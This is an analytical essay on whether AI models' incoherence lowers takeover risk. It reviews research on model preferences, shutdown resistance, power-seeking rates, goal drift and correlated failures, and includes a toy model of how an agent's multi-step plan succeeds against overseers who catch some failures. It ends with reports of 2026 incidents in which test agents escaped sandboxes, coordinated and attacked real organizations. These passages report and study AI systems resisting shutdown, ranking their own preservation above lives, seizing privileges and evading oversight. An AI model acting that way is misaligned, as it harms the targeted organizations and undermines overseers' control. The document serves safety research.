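Current models rank very different outcomes in much the same order each time researchers ask, but their finer preferences shift with the setting. How often they seek power or resist being switched off depends heavily on the model, the task and the prompt. Researchers can't measure error-incoherence in preferences, which have no correct answer, so they check whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. They measure power-seeking by counting how often an agent seeks power in different situations.

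### Choices that fit one ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a devastating asteroid strike. They showed each model two events at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They also swapped the order, since some models favour whichever option comes first.

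Mazeika and colleagues then counted how often a model's choices among three events formed a cycle. Choosing between each pair of events can produce eight patterns, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time. The rate fell sharply as models became more capable, and was below 1 percent for the largest models.

They also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They assumed that the utility of an event varies around an average, μ, with a variance of σ². The chance that the model prefers x to y is then

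P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the averages are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If they differ by 1 and the two variances add up to 1, it is 84 percent. The larger the model, the better this function predicted its choices.

Larger models also behaved more like expected utility maximizers in other ways. They valued a gamble at closer to the average value of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time.

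Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less willing to accept futures in which their own preferences had changed, but say their results don't show that today's models actively resist changes to their values. Larger models were also more strongly opposed to gaining power through physical force, though models of all sizes moderately liked other kinds of power.

All of this is evidence that the models' preferences are consistent. We can infer little from it about whether they pursue a single goal, because a ranking that covers kayaks, poverty and asteroids resembles that of a shopper who trades off a hundred goods.

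### When "no preference" is an option

The most widely discussed result concerns exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives saved. Because of the logarithm, a modest gap in utility becomes a large exchange rate. Suppose a is 0.5 for both countries and b is 1.15 higher for Japan, on a scale where most utilities lie between about −3 and 3. One Japanese life is then worth N American lives when 0.5 ln N = 1.15, which gives N ≈ 10. If a different wording cut the gap to 0.7, the rate would fall to about 4.

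Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the forced choice had produced these preferences. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "No preference" every time. When they removed the midpoint, it favoured some countries again.

The two findings are compatible. Someone who says they don't mind whether they have tea or coffee may still take tea every time they have to choose. Mazeika and colleagues had also noticed that the model may deny favouring any country if asked directly. The neutral option shows what GPT-4o endorses, and the forced choice shows which way it leans. But the exchange rate probably exaggerates the lean, because a model that declines to favour either side of an even comparison seems unlikely to give up ten lives for one. Khan and colleagues tested only one model in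 this way and averaged its ratings instead of fitting utilities, so they didn't exactly repeat the original experiment.

They also gave five models an international opinion survey and changed only its format, either reversing the order of the answers or asking for an answer's number instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. In a simulated hiring task, asking models to explain their reasoning before rating two cover letters changed which letters they favoured.

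### The same choice in a different setting

Mazeika and colleagues had checked for this kind of instability by translating the questions, rewording them, adding typing errors, and placing them after pages of software code. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept nearly the same rankings throughout. But none of these tests varied what the model was doing when it chose.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices five models made between outcomes while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script with the choices they made without a writing task. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

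The rankings of 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of settings, and the typical outcome moved only 2.5 places. Even so, about 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The ratio of the values a model placed on two outcomes also varied across the five settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest.

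The outcomes whose rankings changed most between settings included human lives, animal welfare and the model's own preservation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing changes to itself above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings, so a developer who asked the question only on its own would have missed this.

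Ordinary noise doesn't explain these shifts. In a related test of how Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries, changing the setting produced significant differences in 37 percent of comparisons, versus 10 percent for rewording the question and 5 percent for changing how much randomness the model used.

Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the setting changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants. A model writing a Reddit post for someone may choose whatever suits a Reddit post, much as a speechwriter does. They argue that under either explanation, safety tests in one setting offer limited assurance about another. This seems correct, because a harmful act does the same damage either way.

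### Improving one of the options

If you prefer a new park to a new library, you should still prefer the park when it has more trees. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) builds a test from this idea. The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After checks by people and an AI judge, they kept 100 of these "ladders" and compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each.

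A model passed on a given ladder and statement if a better version never won less often than a worse one. The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5 percent. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time, so they weren't confused about which versions were better.

Size didn't reliably help, but letting a model reason before it answered did, at least in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family.

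| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The pass rate is a flawed measure. A single tiny dip counts as failing the whole ladder, so a model can fail most ladders even when its choices closely follow the intended order. A model could also score 100 percent by always rejecting the ladder's outcome, however good the version, because it would never break the order. This may have helped the top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, which passed 80 percent of the time with reasoning, though its average win rate barely rose from the worst version to the best.

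But the ladders show why a model can avoid cycles and still contradict itself. Suppose a change of setting or comparison adds 0.5 to the utility a model gives one outcome. That can reverse the order of two outcomes that were 0.3 apart, but not of two that were 3 apart. Most triples drawn from a list that includes kayaks and asteroid strikes contain some large gaps, so a test on such a list finds few contradictions. Ajayi and colleagues' ladders take small steps, and Trhlik and colleagues looked at changes in individual ranks, so both tests are much better at finding reversals between outcomes with similar utilities.

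Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models were more consistent, but in Trhlik and colleagues' experiments the setting affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 most and Llama 3.1 8B least. More capable models may pick up on more of the setting, but five models are too few to establish a trend.

### Choices with consequences

In most of these experiments, the model's choice has no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead had 20 models work on whichever task they picked. The models chose among 200 Quora-style questions in one set of choices, and among 180 professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, in another.

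On the Quora questions, more capable models had lower rates of cycles (correlation −0.67). This supports the trend Mazeika and colleagues found, using a different method and material. But some of the weaker models strongly favoured either the first or the second option, regardless of its content. Because the researchers shuffled the positions, such a model produces cycles by chance. Without the strongly biased models, the correlation was −0.60 on the Quora questions and −0.25 on the professional tasks, where it was too weak to distinguish from zero.

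Wang and colleagues prefer the full results because a model whose choices depend on position is inconsistent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for judging whether a model's choices are consistent. The smaller figures are more informative about whether more capable models develop firmer values, and they leave the trend on professional tasks unproven.

The study also found preferences that developers had no obvious reason to train. Models tended to choose the shorter version of dull tasks, such as converting temperatures, but did so less for creative tasks. This difference was larger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions when the asker wouldn't want to hear the honest answer.

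Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first used the usual procedure to fit utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. If the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

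Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, since texts written after a plain appeal to try hard won 76.8 percent of comparisons. Texts written to fund something harmful won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against texts with no sponsor, so a promised consequence could also affect the writing.

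This is good evidence that a model's consistent ranking of outcomes need not affect its work. It doesn't show whether a model would act to protect itself or gain access, because the promised outcomes concerned religions, animals, countries and political policies, none of which affected the model. The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed.

### How far the rate of power-seeking moves

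Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment tested whether models facing replacement in high-stakes scenarios would act against the organization they worked for. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), which compares such studies, notes that earlier work on realistic scenarios involving self-preservation and resources found low base rates. Those rates were highly sensitive to short prompt additions that encouraged the model to act independently. A high rate under pressure and a low rate in ordinary conditions can both be accurate because they describe different situations.

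Azarm and colleagues tested an extreme case of this sensitivity. Power-seeking was rare in their ordinary tasks, but they also did 40 runs in which the system prompt told the models to acquire more system privileges, go beyond their assigned tasks and persist when told to stop. Their automated judge flagged all 40. Even allowing for the small sample, the true rate under these instructions is probably above 90 percent.

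The 40 runs mainly show that the models were able to take privileges and that the judge could recognize when they did. A model that takes privileges because its operator asked it to is being obedient. But the result matters for misuse, because a few sentences were enough to turn an occasional lapse into nearly consistent behavior.

Shutdown experiments vary in a similar way. In the best-known one, Schlatter and colleagues (2025) had models answer a series of questions and told them partway through that requesting the next question would run a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts this as evidence that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions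 the much stronger claim that future systems will resist even if that would lead to an existential catastrophe. A model that keeps answering may be trying to preserve itself or just to finish the questions.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) uses a method that can turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test. The table gives the share of responses that failed to comply with a scheduled shutdown, for seven models on three sets of tasks.

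| Source of the tasks | Average of the models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 1.0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| SWE-chat | 1.2% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 6.4% | 0% | 16.8% |

A developer who tested only on SWE-bench Verified would have concluded that non-compliance was rare in every model. The differences between small rates are too uncertain to rank the models precisely, but the gap between Terminal-Bench 2 and the other two sets is much larger than the statistical uncertainty.

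These rates also pool many tasks, so they don't show whether a few tasks trigger the behaviour every time or many trigger it occasionally.

Sensitivity to the prompt doesn't prove incoherence either, because a maximizer like Agent M would also respond to a change in incentives. A more informative test would vary the stakes and the incidental details separately. *PropensityBench* (2025) does something like varying the stakes by raising pressure in nine levels, for example from a deadline more than six months away to one less than an hour away. Other scales vary money, computing power and access to restricted information. A test that varied both stakes and details would still fail if M recognized it, and Wang and colleagues note that recent models are often aware that they are being evaluated.

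### Does an agent keep the goal it starts with?

Rates of power-seeking don't show whether an agent would stick with a plan over a long task. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures how far agents' later behaviour departs from a goal given in their instructions. In some tests, the environment presents competing goals. In others, the agent first pursues a different goal as a means to its main one, and the researchers check whether it returns to the main goal.

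Every agent tested drifted further from its goal when the task was long and required it to adapt, and when something pushed it towards another goal. Agents of different capability drifted by widely different amounts. There was also evidence that agents drift partly because a model becomes more likely to continue the pattern in the text in front of it as that text grows longer.

A small chance of drifting at each step adds up over a long job. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of abandoning its goal at each step and never returns to it once it has. It would still have the goal in about 90 percent of runs after 100 steps, but in only about 37 percent after 1,000. If the chance rises as the text grows, as the pattern-matching result suggests, the agent would keep its goal even less often on long jobs.

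Models also sometimes fail to persist at long tasks. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that used the original study's code, cites Backlund and Petersson's Vending-Bench (2025), in which models run a simulated vending machine business. Even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically over runs of more than 20 million tokens. The cause could have been lost skill, muddled records or a changed goal.

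This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that long stretches of software code barely affected a model's preferences. They interrupted the code with an isolated question, and the model only had to give its usual answer. In the drift experiments, the model had to act on a goal repeatedly, with a growing record of its own earlier actions in its context. A model can therefore have consistent preferences throughout a long context and still lose track of its task.

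Poor persistence makes a long, deliberate campaign for power less likely to succeed. More worryingly, drift can also lead an agent to seek power for no further purpose. After spending hours gathering money or access as a step towards its assigned goal, an agent may keep gathering them once the step is complete, because that is the pattern it has been following.

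## Can scattered tendencies add up to a catastrophe?

An agent that keeps gathering access out of habit has no plan for using it. On the hot mess view, the worst we should expect from such agents is something like an industrial accident, because their lapses don't add up to a coordinated effort against people. Critics reply that a powerful enough agent can do enormous damage without a consistent aim. This is a good objection to the claim that incoherence makes AI safe, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that incoherence makes a deliberate takeover less likely.

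### Amoebas, gorillas and Congress

The best-known version of the reply comes from Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, in the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Gwern restates Sohl-Dickstein's argument as follows: a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent; more powerful agents are less coherent; so powerful agents can't harm weaker ones, and humans are safe from superintelligent AI. Gwern rejects the first premise as plainly false, and so sees no need to argue about the survey behind the second.

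Gwern rewrites the essay from an amoeba's point of view to show that incoherent agents can still be dangerous. The amoeba concedes that a human who inflexibly maximized food hygiene might wipe out amoebas with bleach and soap, but concludes that amoebas needn't worry because humans are inconsistent and self-sabotaging. Yet people kill amoebas every time they clean a sink. Powerful agents harm weaker ones on purpose, by accident and as a side effect they never notice. Gwern has also broken thermostats, which are perfectly coherent, and points out that the US Congress makes binding laws despite the low coherence score raters gave it.

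The restatement is unfair to Sohl-Dickstein, who said people should worry less about extinction, not that incoherent systems are harmless. Gwern also considers a milder version, in which incoherence makes a powerful agent less harmful than its power would suggest, and asks how much less harmful, which nobody has established.

The amoeba comparison is also weaker than it seems. People have killed countless amoebas without endangering amoebas as a group, and Gwern remarks in the same thread that amoebas live everywhere people do. A reader of *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* gave the more worrying example of gorillas, whose fate humans control despite sabotaging themselves. People endangered gorillas without setting out to, by hunting them and clearing their forests for other reasons. Gorillas, like humans, breed slowly and need a lot of land.

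But in all of these cases, the messy agent already has the power. Congress didn't have to seize the right to make laws. A defender of the hot mess view can fairly ask how an erratic system would gain power when people are trying to stop it. One commenter answered that a second species wouldn't need to be supercoherent to kill us or confine us, because "human levels of coherence will do fine". Lauro Langosco, another commenter, argued that what matters is how much influence a system has over its surroundings. Humans are a hot mess, but they build roads and helicopters, which would never appear by accident.

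A comment on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* distinguishes two kinds of coherence to explain how both sides can be right. Relative coherence is how well a system coordinates its parts compared with what small rearrangements of them could achieve. Absolute coherence is how much it can coordinate in total. A nematode worm may have more relative coherence than a human, but it would be a much safer neighbour for a young orca civilization because it has far less absolute coherence.

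### Capability times coherence

Sohl-Dickstein had raised this possibility himself. He wrote that the capability an entity applies to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with a total capability of 10 that applies 0.9 of it coherently has an effective capability of 9, while a system with a total of 100 that applies only 0.3 coherently has an effective capability of 30. The second system would be weaker only if its coherent fraction fell below 0.09.

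So the question is whether coherence falls faster than capability rises. The 2023 survey can't answer it because its raters only ranked entities, and a ranking doesn't show whether one is a tenth less coherent than the next or ten times less. Sohl-Dickstein thought researchers could and should measure effective capability by experiment.

Gwern doubts that anyone can measure an agent's "power" without already including its difficulty in being coherent. This seems right for the usual tests of AI systems. A model's score on programming tasks already reflects the runs that failed because it lost track of what it was doing. Anyone who forecasts danger from such scores, and then lowers the forecast because the model is incoherent, counts the same weakness twice. Another commenter proposed replacing "intelligence" with "intelligence times coherence" throughout the classic arguments, and thought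 they would still hold.

The formula also leaves out the capability that a system doesn't apply coherently, which is 1 for the small system and 70 for the large one. Some of it may go to waste, as when a model writes pages of reasoning and then gives no answer. But if it goes into actions that serve no steady purpose, the large system does far more that nobody intended. Effective power therefore measures how well a system can pursue an aim, and is a poor guide to the accidents it may cause.

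### Rare lapses in a million runs

If a model seizes access in 0.1 percent of runs, a 300-run test has about a 74 percent chance of missing the behavior, yet it will happen about 1,000 times in a million runs of ordinary use. Testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and about 30,000 if it were ten times rarer.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such events from small tests. Instead of recording only whether a query produced the behaviour, they estimated its elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one answer to that query will show the behaviour. The chance of at least one bad answer to n queries is then

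1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

A few queries that are unusually likely to produce the behaviour often account for much of this risk. But Jones and colleagues also found that the risk can be high when no single query is very likely to produce it, because small chances add up.

The forecasts rely on a pattern in p, the probability that the worst query in a sample produces the behaviour. Each time the sample grows tenfold, −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor. Suppose p is 0.1 percent for the worst of 100 queries and 1 percent for the worst of 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or to two-thirds of its earlier value. If the pattern continues, it will be about 3.1 for 10,000 queries and 1.4 for a million, which correspond to probabilities of about 5 and 26 percent. So the results of 1,000 queries, none with a probability above 1 percent, can be used to predict that a million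 queries would include one that produces the behaviour about a quarter of the time.

They tested this on power-seeking choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts that cast an AI model as an assistant in fields such as sales and medicine. The assistant then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option increased its power, kept it running or moved its own data to an outside location. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability of a bad choice that any prompt would produce in a set of up to 90,000. Their forecasts were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. When no prompt in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, the average error was 0.14.

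This is useful evidence that rare tendencies follow a pattern, but the researchers warn that a model's answers to invented questions might not match its behaviour in open-ended situations. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real users will bring situations that no tester thought of.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small, openly available models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass their safety training. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely answer, 1.6 percent of the requests produced something harmful. When the researchers collected 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Innocent rewording also changed the odds. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a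 harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 percent with the worst of 25 rewordings.

Collecting 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then gave those answers less weight to compensate. For example, an answer that is 100 times more likely from the altered model than from the original counts as a hundredth of an answer. This matched the results of the full sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the method requires access to the model's internals, and the experiments covered only single replies from models that don't reason first, so nobody has shown that it works for agents on long tasks.

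A thousand lapses are not necessarily a catastrophe, because the danger depends on where they happen. If the model has added its own key to 1,000 unimportant servers, engineers have 1,000 small repairs to make. But if 1 in 10,000 lapses happens somewhere it can do severe harm, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 lapses will happen in such a place.

Both numbers will probably grow. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives wider use as one of three reasons why risk rises. People currently keep AI systems away from high-stakes work, or check their output, largely because the systems aren't good enough to trust with more. More capable systems will do more work with more access. If use and the share of lapses that happen in dangerous places each grow tenfold, the expected number of severe cases rises from 0.1 to 10, even if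 the model is no more inclined to misbehave.

### Copies that fail together

If 1,000 lapses are spread over a year, people can respond to the early ones before the later ones occur, but if they all happen on one morning, people may have no time to respond. If 1,000 copies of a model each lapse on 1 day in 1,000, independently of one another, there will be about one lapse a day, and the chance of ten or more on any given day is about one in ten million. If every copy instead lapses whenever a certain kind of message arrives, which happens on 1 day in 1,000, the average is still one lapse a day, but typically no copy lapses for years and then all 1,000 lapse at once.

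Engineers have seen this problem in ordinary software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Knight and Leveson tested the idea that independently written versions of a program will rarely fail together. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents using 23 models, and again found many shared failures. The problem is worse when one model writes, defends and tests the software, since it will tend to overlook the same flaws when checking as when writing.

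Different models often make the same mistakes, too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option much more often than the third of the time expected by chance, and more accurate models had more closely correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

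That 87 percent measures how often the models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure: of the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, the share on which both give the same wrong answer. Two models that agree on 87 percent of their joint errors score only about 5 percent if each is wrong on 10 percent of questions, independently of the other, but 87 percent if they are always wrong on the same questions.

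The Colombian results give some evidence that the models did miss the same questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The vote could have lost to the best model just because most of the voters were weaker. But if their errors were independent, 15 voters who were each right only 80 percent of the time would reach more than 99 percent by majority.

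Forecasting gives a clearer picture of what shared errors cost. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. For human forecasters, it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If every forecaster's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average error of N forecasters has a variance of

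ρ + (1 − ρ)/N.

For three people with a correlation of 0.2, this is 0.47. For three models with a correlation of 0.77, it is 0.85, and adding more similar models could not bring it below 0.77. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) derives a similar floor on the average loss in the worst cases for a fleet of agents built on one model. This result comes from a mathematical model of the fleet, so it shows what shared errors would do, but not how strongly real agents share them.

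Some evidence comes from interacting agents. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that groups of agents writing and reviewing code cut the total rate of security flaws by up to half. But some types of flaw became more common with each round, partly because the reviewers were overconfident, and the same types increased with different models. In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more alike than two weaker models from the same company. When the agents received adversarial information, they failed together, and the market's tracking error was five to seven times what noise alone produced. The study didn't test whether the effect persists as the number of agents grows.

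Most of these experiments compare different models, but the danger here comes mainly from many copies of one model. Copies share all their training, yet Hägele and colleagues found in their hot mess measurements that copies often err differently on long tasks. When error-incoherence on a task is high, copies facing the same situation mostly don't fail together. This is reassuring, and more relevant here than the claim that the finding rules out a dangerous goal.

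Copies can still become more dangerous at the same moment. Say a company changes the instructions for all 1,000 copies, and the new wording raises each copy's daily chance of a lapse from 0.1 to 20 percent. About 200 copies will lapse on the first day, although each lapse still depends on chance. Angell and colleagues' rewordings changed the odds by much more than this, and in Azarm and colleagues' tests, a few sentences made the models take privileges in all 40 runs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single hostile prompt or unusual case could set off every agent built on one model, and that the agents' agreement would make the result look reliable.

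Telling copies to behave differently from one another may not solve this. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that models made more similar choices than people did when they had no incentive to agree. Models were much better than people at coordinating on the same action, but much worse at choosing different ones.

### When a plan needs ten steps

So far the harm has come from single lapses, or from many at once. A takeover would require a long series of actions that depend on each other, and here inconsistency can protect people a great deal. The following toy model, which uses invented numbers, illustrates why.

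An agent's plan has k steps, and the agent keeps to the plan at each step with probability c. One attempt therefore succeeds with probability s = cᵏ. When an attempt fails, overseers catch the agent with probability 0.1 and stop it for good. Otherwise it starts again from the beginning, as many times as it needs. Let P be the chance that it succeeds before anyone catches it. It either succeeds at once or fails unnoticed and is back where it started, so

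P = s + (1 − s) × 0.9 × P,

which gives

P = s / (s + 0.1(1 − s)).

| Steps in the plan | Chance of success before capture, c = 0.9 | Chance of success before capture, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 91% |
| 3 | 96% | 59% |
| 10 | 84% | 1% |
| 30 | 31% | About 1 in 100 million |

For a one-step plan, the erratic agent is almost as dangerous as the steady one, because it can try again. For a ten-step plan, it completes every step about once in 1,000 attempts, and overseers will usually have caught it after about ten attempts. Multiplying capability by a coherent fraction, as Sohl-Dickstein suggested, doesn't account for how a modest loss of persistence compounds at every step of a long plan.

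The protection also depends on how often the overseers catch failed attempts. If they catch only 1 in 100, the erratic agent's chance of completing the ten-step plan rises from 1 percent to 9 percent, and if they catch none, the agent eventually succeeds.

The model also leaves out several things that would make scattered agents more dangerous. One is that real agents can save their work. If the erratic agent, or the next copy, can resume at the step where the last attempt failed, the chance of completing ten steps rises from 1 percent to 39 percent. A shared file of notes can therefore provide much of the coherence that the individual agents lack.

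Copies can also work in parallel. If 100 organizations each have an erratic agent, and catching one doesn't stop the others, the chance that at least one completes the ten steps is about 62 percent. Copies that cooperate, as some did in 2026 incidents, could do better by dividing up the steps or checking each other's work.

Failed attempts cause no harm in the model, but in reality they might. In the ten-step case, the erratic agent makes about ten failed attempts before the series ends, while the steady one makes fewer than two. If every failure takes down a hospital's computers, and a successful plan wouldn't be much worse than that, people might prefer to face the steady agent.

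Correcting some other omissions would support the hot mess view. The model assumes that the agent returns to the same plan after every failure. Agent T has no such plan and its lapses are unrelated, so the model greatly exaggerates the danger of a takeover by T. An agent with a steady goal could also choose a moment when nobody was looking, to lower its chance of being caught. The model assumes that both agents have the same overseers and plan, so it understates the difference between Agents M and T.

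### What the hot mess view gets right

The strongest argument for the view is that people tend to correct failures they can see. Suppose people have a 10 percent chance of noticing each lapse. It will take them about ten lapses on average to notice one, and the chance that they miss all of the first 44 is only about 1 percent. If they then find and fix the cause, a tendency that would have produced 1,000 lapses in a million runs produces about ten. Sharing one model helps here because a repair reaches every copy. This is the sound part of Sohl-Dickstein's claim that incoherence would be visible early.

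Relying on early lapses as warnings works only if people fix the problems they find. A company may notice a lapse and add a line to the system's instructions, which may only make the tendency rarer and harder to see. The approach also fails if one of the first lapses is catastrophic.

Errors can also cancel out. If 100 trading agents each buy or sell one share at random, their net effect will typically be about 10 shares, or 10 percent of the total traded. With 10,000 agents, it would be about 100 shares, or 1 percent. Gwern points out that the imbalance shrinks as a share of the total but grows in absolute size. For the same reason, an insurer that cares about its largest possible loss can't make itself safe by selling more policies.

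Errors from power-seeking tendencies don't cancel out well, because they all give agents more access. When one agent takes a password it doesn't need, no other agent makes up for it by giving one up. The extra access builds up until somebody removes it, and anyone who gains control of the agents in the meantime, including a criminal, gains all of it.

The damage from an accident is usually limited by what the system controls at the time, and, as Carlsmith observed, people cleaning up passive damage face no active resistance. But the broader the system's access, the less reassuring that limit is.

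### Long plans and single acts

A lasting takeover needs a long plan, because people would resist it and the AI would have to keep control afterwards. Redwood Research notes that even an AI that had escaped its developer's control would have to out-compete humans, which would take a very capable system. Unconnected lapses almost never add up to a lasting takeover. The commenter who thought human levels of coherence would suffice may still be right, because agents that persist about as well as people, keep records and work in large groups aren't scattered the way T is.

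Other disasters need only one irreversible act by an AI, provided that people have already done the earlier work, which may have taken decades. The Hot Mess study's original blog post described an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry", and the plant melts down. A meltdown wouldn't end civilization, but a similar lapse could do far worse if the AI were in charge of launching nuclear weapons or running a laboratory that holds a dangerous pathogen.

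A model does not need a goal of its own to contribute to a catastrophe, because a person can supply the persistence it lacks. Jones and colleagues tested whether models would reveal how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, and noted that for high-stakes risks "even a single failure can be catastrophic". Someone determined to build a weapon can ask the same question thousands of times, and one unsafe answer may give them the missing part of their plan.

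Some cases lie between a single act and a long plan. An agent might copy itself to a server outside its developer's control in a few steps, perhaps because it misread an instruction. This may cause no immediate harm, but it would make later failures harder to catch, and in the toy model, catching fewer failures makes even a ten-step plan much more likely to succeed. If many copies of an AI write the same flaw into widely used software, harm requires no further step from the AI, though someone would still have to exploit the flaw.

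The number of steps left for an AI therefore depends largely on what people connect it to. Redwood Research expects companies to let powerful systems run autonomously, on a massive scale and with substantial access, because this will be very productive. Each such decision reduces the number of steps an agent needs to cause a disaster, while each safeguard it must get past adds to them. In the toy model, adding two steps to a one-step plan cuts the erratic agent's chance of success from 91 to 59 percent, but the steady agent's only from 99 to 96 percent.

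## What do the 2026 incidents with AI agents show?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents attacked real organizations during tests of their hacking skills at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the largest case, hundreds of agents worked together for days towards one narrow aim, a passing score on a test. The other two cases look more like scattered lapses, although one model was responsible for nearly all of those at AISI.

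### Three tests that reached real targets

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also reports that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI's own technical report, published the same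 day as theirs, August 26, says the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access and copied four private code repositories.

In a smaller case, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models between July 25 and 28. Information Security Buzz reports that the agents had internet access and that AISI had switched off some of their safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as trying to trick software maintainers and to slip malicious code into an open-source project. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, these attempts failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

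Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet from test environments and gained access to the systems of three organizations. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found that six were part of these incidents.

| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | AISI | Anthropic |
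|---|---|---|---|
| Runs launched or reviewed | Tens of thousands | 122 | 141,006 |
| Runs involved | About 700 | 10 | 6 |
| Severity | Administrator-level access; private code and data copied | No attempt known to have succeeded | Access to three organizations' systems |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | AISI's security team | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Time to notice | Hugging Face cut the agents off after about two days; OpenAI made the connection after nine | At most three days | Up to three months or so |

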